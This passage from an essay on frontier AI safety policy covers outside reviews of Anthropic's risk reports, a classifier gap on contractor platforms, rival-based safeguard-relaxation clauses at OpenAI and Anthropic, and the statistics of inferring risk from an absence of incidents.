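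Anthropic has nevertheless invited some reviews, all on risks other than misuse. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report and relies only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto this second review but redacted nothing.

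METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) had better terms. The reviewers saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised that threshold's definition on July 8.

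An outside reviewer can therefore contradict the company in public, which a purely internal process would not allow. But under the policy, a reviewer's disagreement has no automatic effect. A stronger rule would keep the stricter safeguards in place until the reviewer and the company agreed, or until the board explained in writing why it had overruled the reviewer.

### Revising upward

Anthropic has also raised its estimates of risk. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed a gap in the safeguards it had switched on in May 2025. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

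A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so Anthropic's usual reviews could not find the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic conceded that before April an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

The company then had a model search the old conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to attack the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But after finding this gap, Anthropic thought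 it more likely that there were others it didn't know about.

It rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low, and corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low." A revisable margin needs this kind of correction, because the new evidence concerned the safeguards and not the models' capabilities. The correction would have been more useful with numbers. Mowshowitz points out that there seems to be no strict definition of "low" or "very low", so nobody can work out how much stricter the safeguards should become.

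A review date alone would not have caught this problem. Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open, but had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible route to misuse. Each review therefore needs to list every way to reach the model and check that the safeguards are running on each one. If even 1 percent of harmful use went through an unprotected route, the invented cyber model's 170-fold reduction would be impossible, as it would be with careless vetting.

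Anthropic has since tightened further. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has stated in its policy since April that it may pause even when no rule requires it. Like a margin, a voluntary pause needs a condition for ending it, or commercial pressure may decide when it ends.

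### When a rival has weaker safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

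Anthropic had a similar clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic now starts with weaker commitments and adds stronger ones if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

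The case for such clauses depends on attackers switching to the less protected model. Suppose one developer's safeguards reduce harmful use 100-fold and a rival's only 10-fold. If every attacker moves to the rival, 10 percent of the harmful use remains, and the first developer can relax to 10-fold without increasing it. But if attackers are split evenly and don't switch, 5.5 percent remains, and relaxing to 10-fold would raise that to 10 percent. So a developer needs evidence about how many attackers switch before using the clause.

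OpenAI's clause is open to the same objection as Google's allowance for rivals' public models, which is that the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but it can still lower them when the rival does. Williams and Freund add that such a clause gives a company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger is small even when it isn't.

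These clauses would be safer if an outside evaluator tested the rival's model and safeguards before a developer invoked the clauses, and if the relaxation ended automatically when the rival tightened its safeguards. Anthropic already requires its board and trustees to approve a risk report when comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

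### When a lack of incidents is evidence

A developer may also want to loosen its safeguards because nothing has gone wrong. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on p, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without an event therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent.

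Even if none of the 50,000 people in the contractor gap misused the unguarded models, the true share of people who would could still be as high as 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 people in a product with 100 million users. That limit assumes that Anthropic's search would have caught every case. If it would have caught only half, the limit doubles to 12 in 100,000. Contractors may also differ from the public, especially if most of them never learned that the classifiers were off.

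For catastrophes, it is better to count trials in years. A model that has been public for 18 months without a catastrophic attack could still be causing an average of two a year. Showing that the rate is below one a century would take about 300 years without an attack, and the models and attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

A quiet period is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Without safeguards, the invented cyber model would add 100 successful attacks a year. A 20-fold reduction would leave five a year, with a 0.7 percent chance of a year with no added attacks. A 170-fold reduction would leave about 0.6 a year and raise that chance to 55 percent. A quiet year would therefore strongly suggest that the safeguards reduce attacks more than 20-fold.

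This depends on the developer finding out about the attacks. If it can trace only one in ten attacks to its model, the chances of a year with no known attacks are 61 and 94 percent, so a quiet year is weak evidence. The developer would then learn more by counting attempts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes misuse in seven areas, including biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their stricter safeguards may be part of the reason, but attackers also had little chance to use either model, because Fable had been public only since June and few organisations had Mythos.

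Incidents can be just as easy to misread. The cyber developer should expect about one added attack every 20 months even if its safeguards achieve the full 170-fold reduction, so a single attack is no reason to tighten them. But if a developer expected one catastrophic attack per century and one happened in the first year, the developer should conclude that its estimate was probably wrong, because the estimate implied only about a 1 percent chance of an attack that year.
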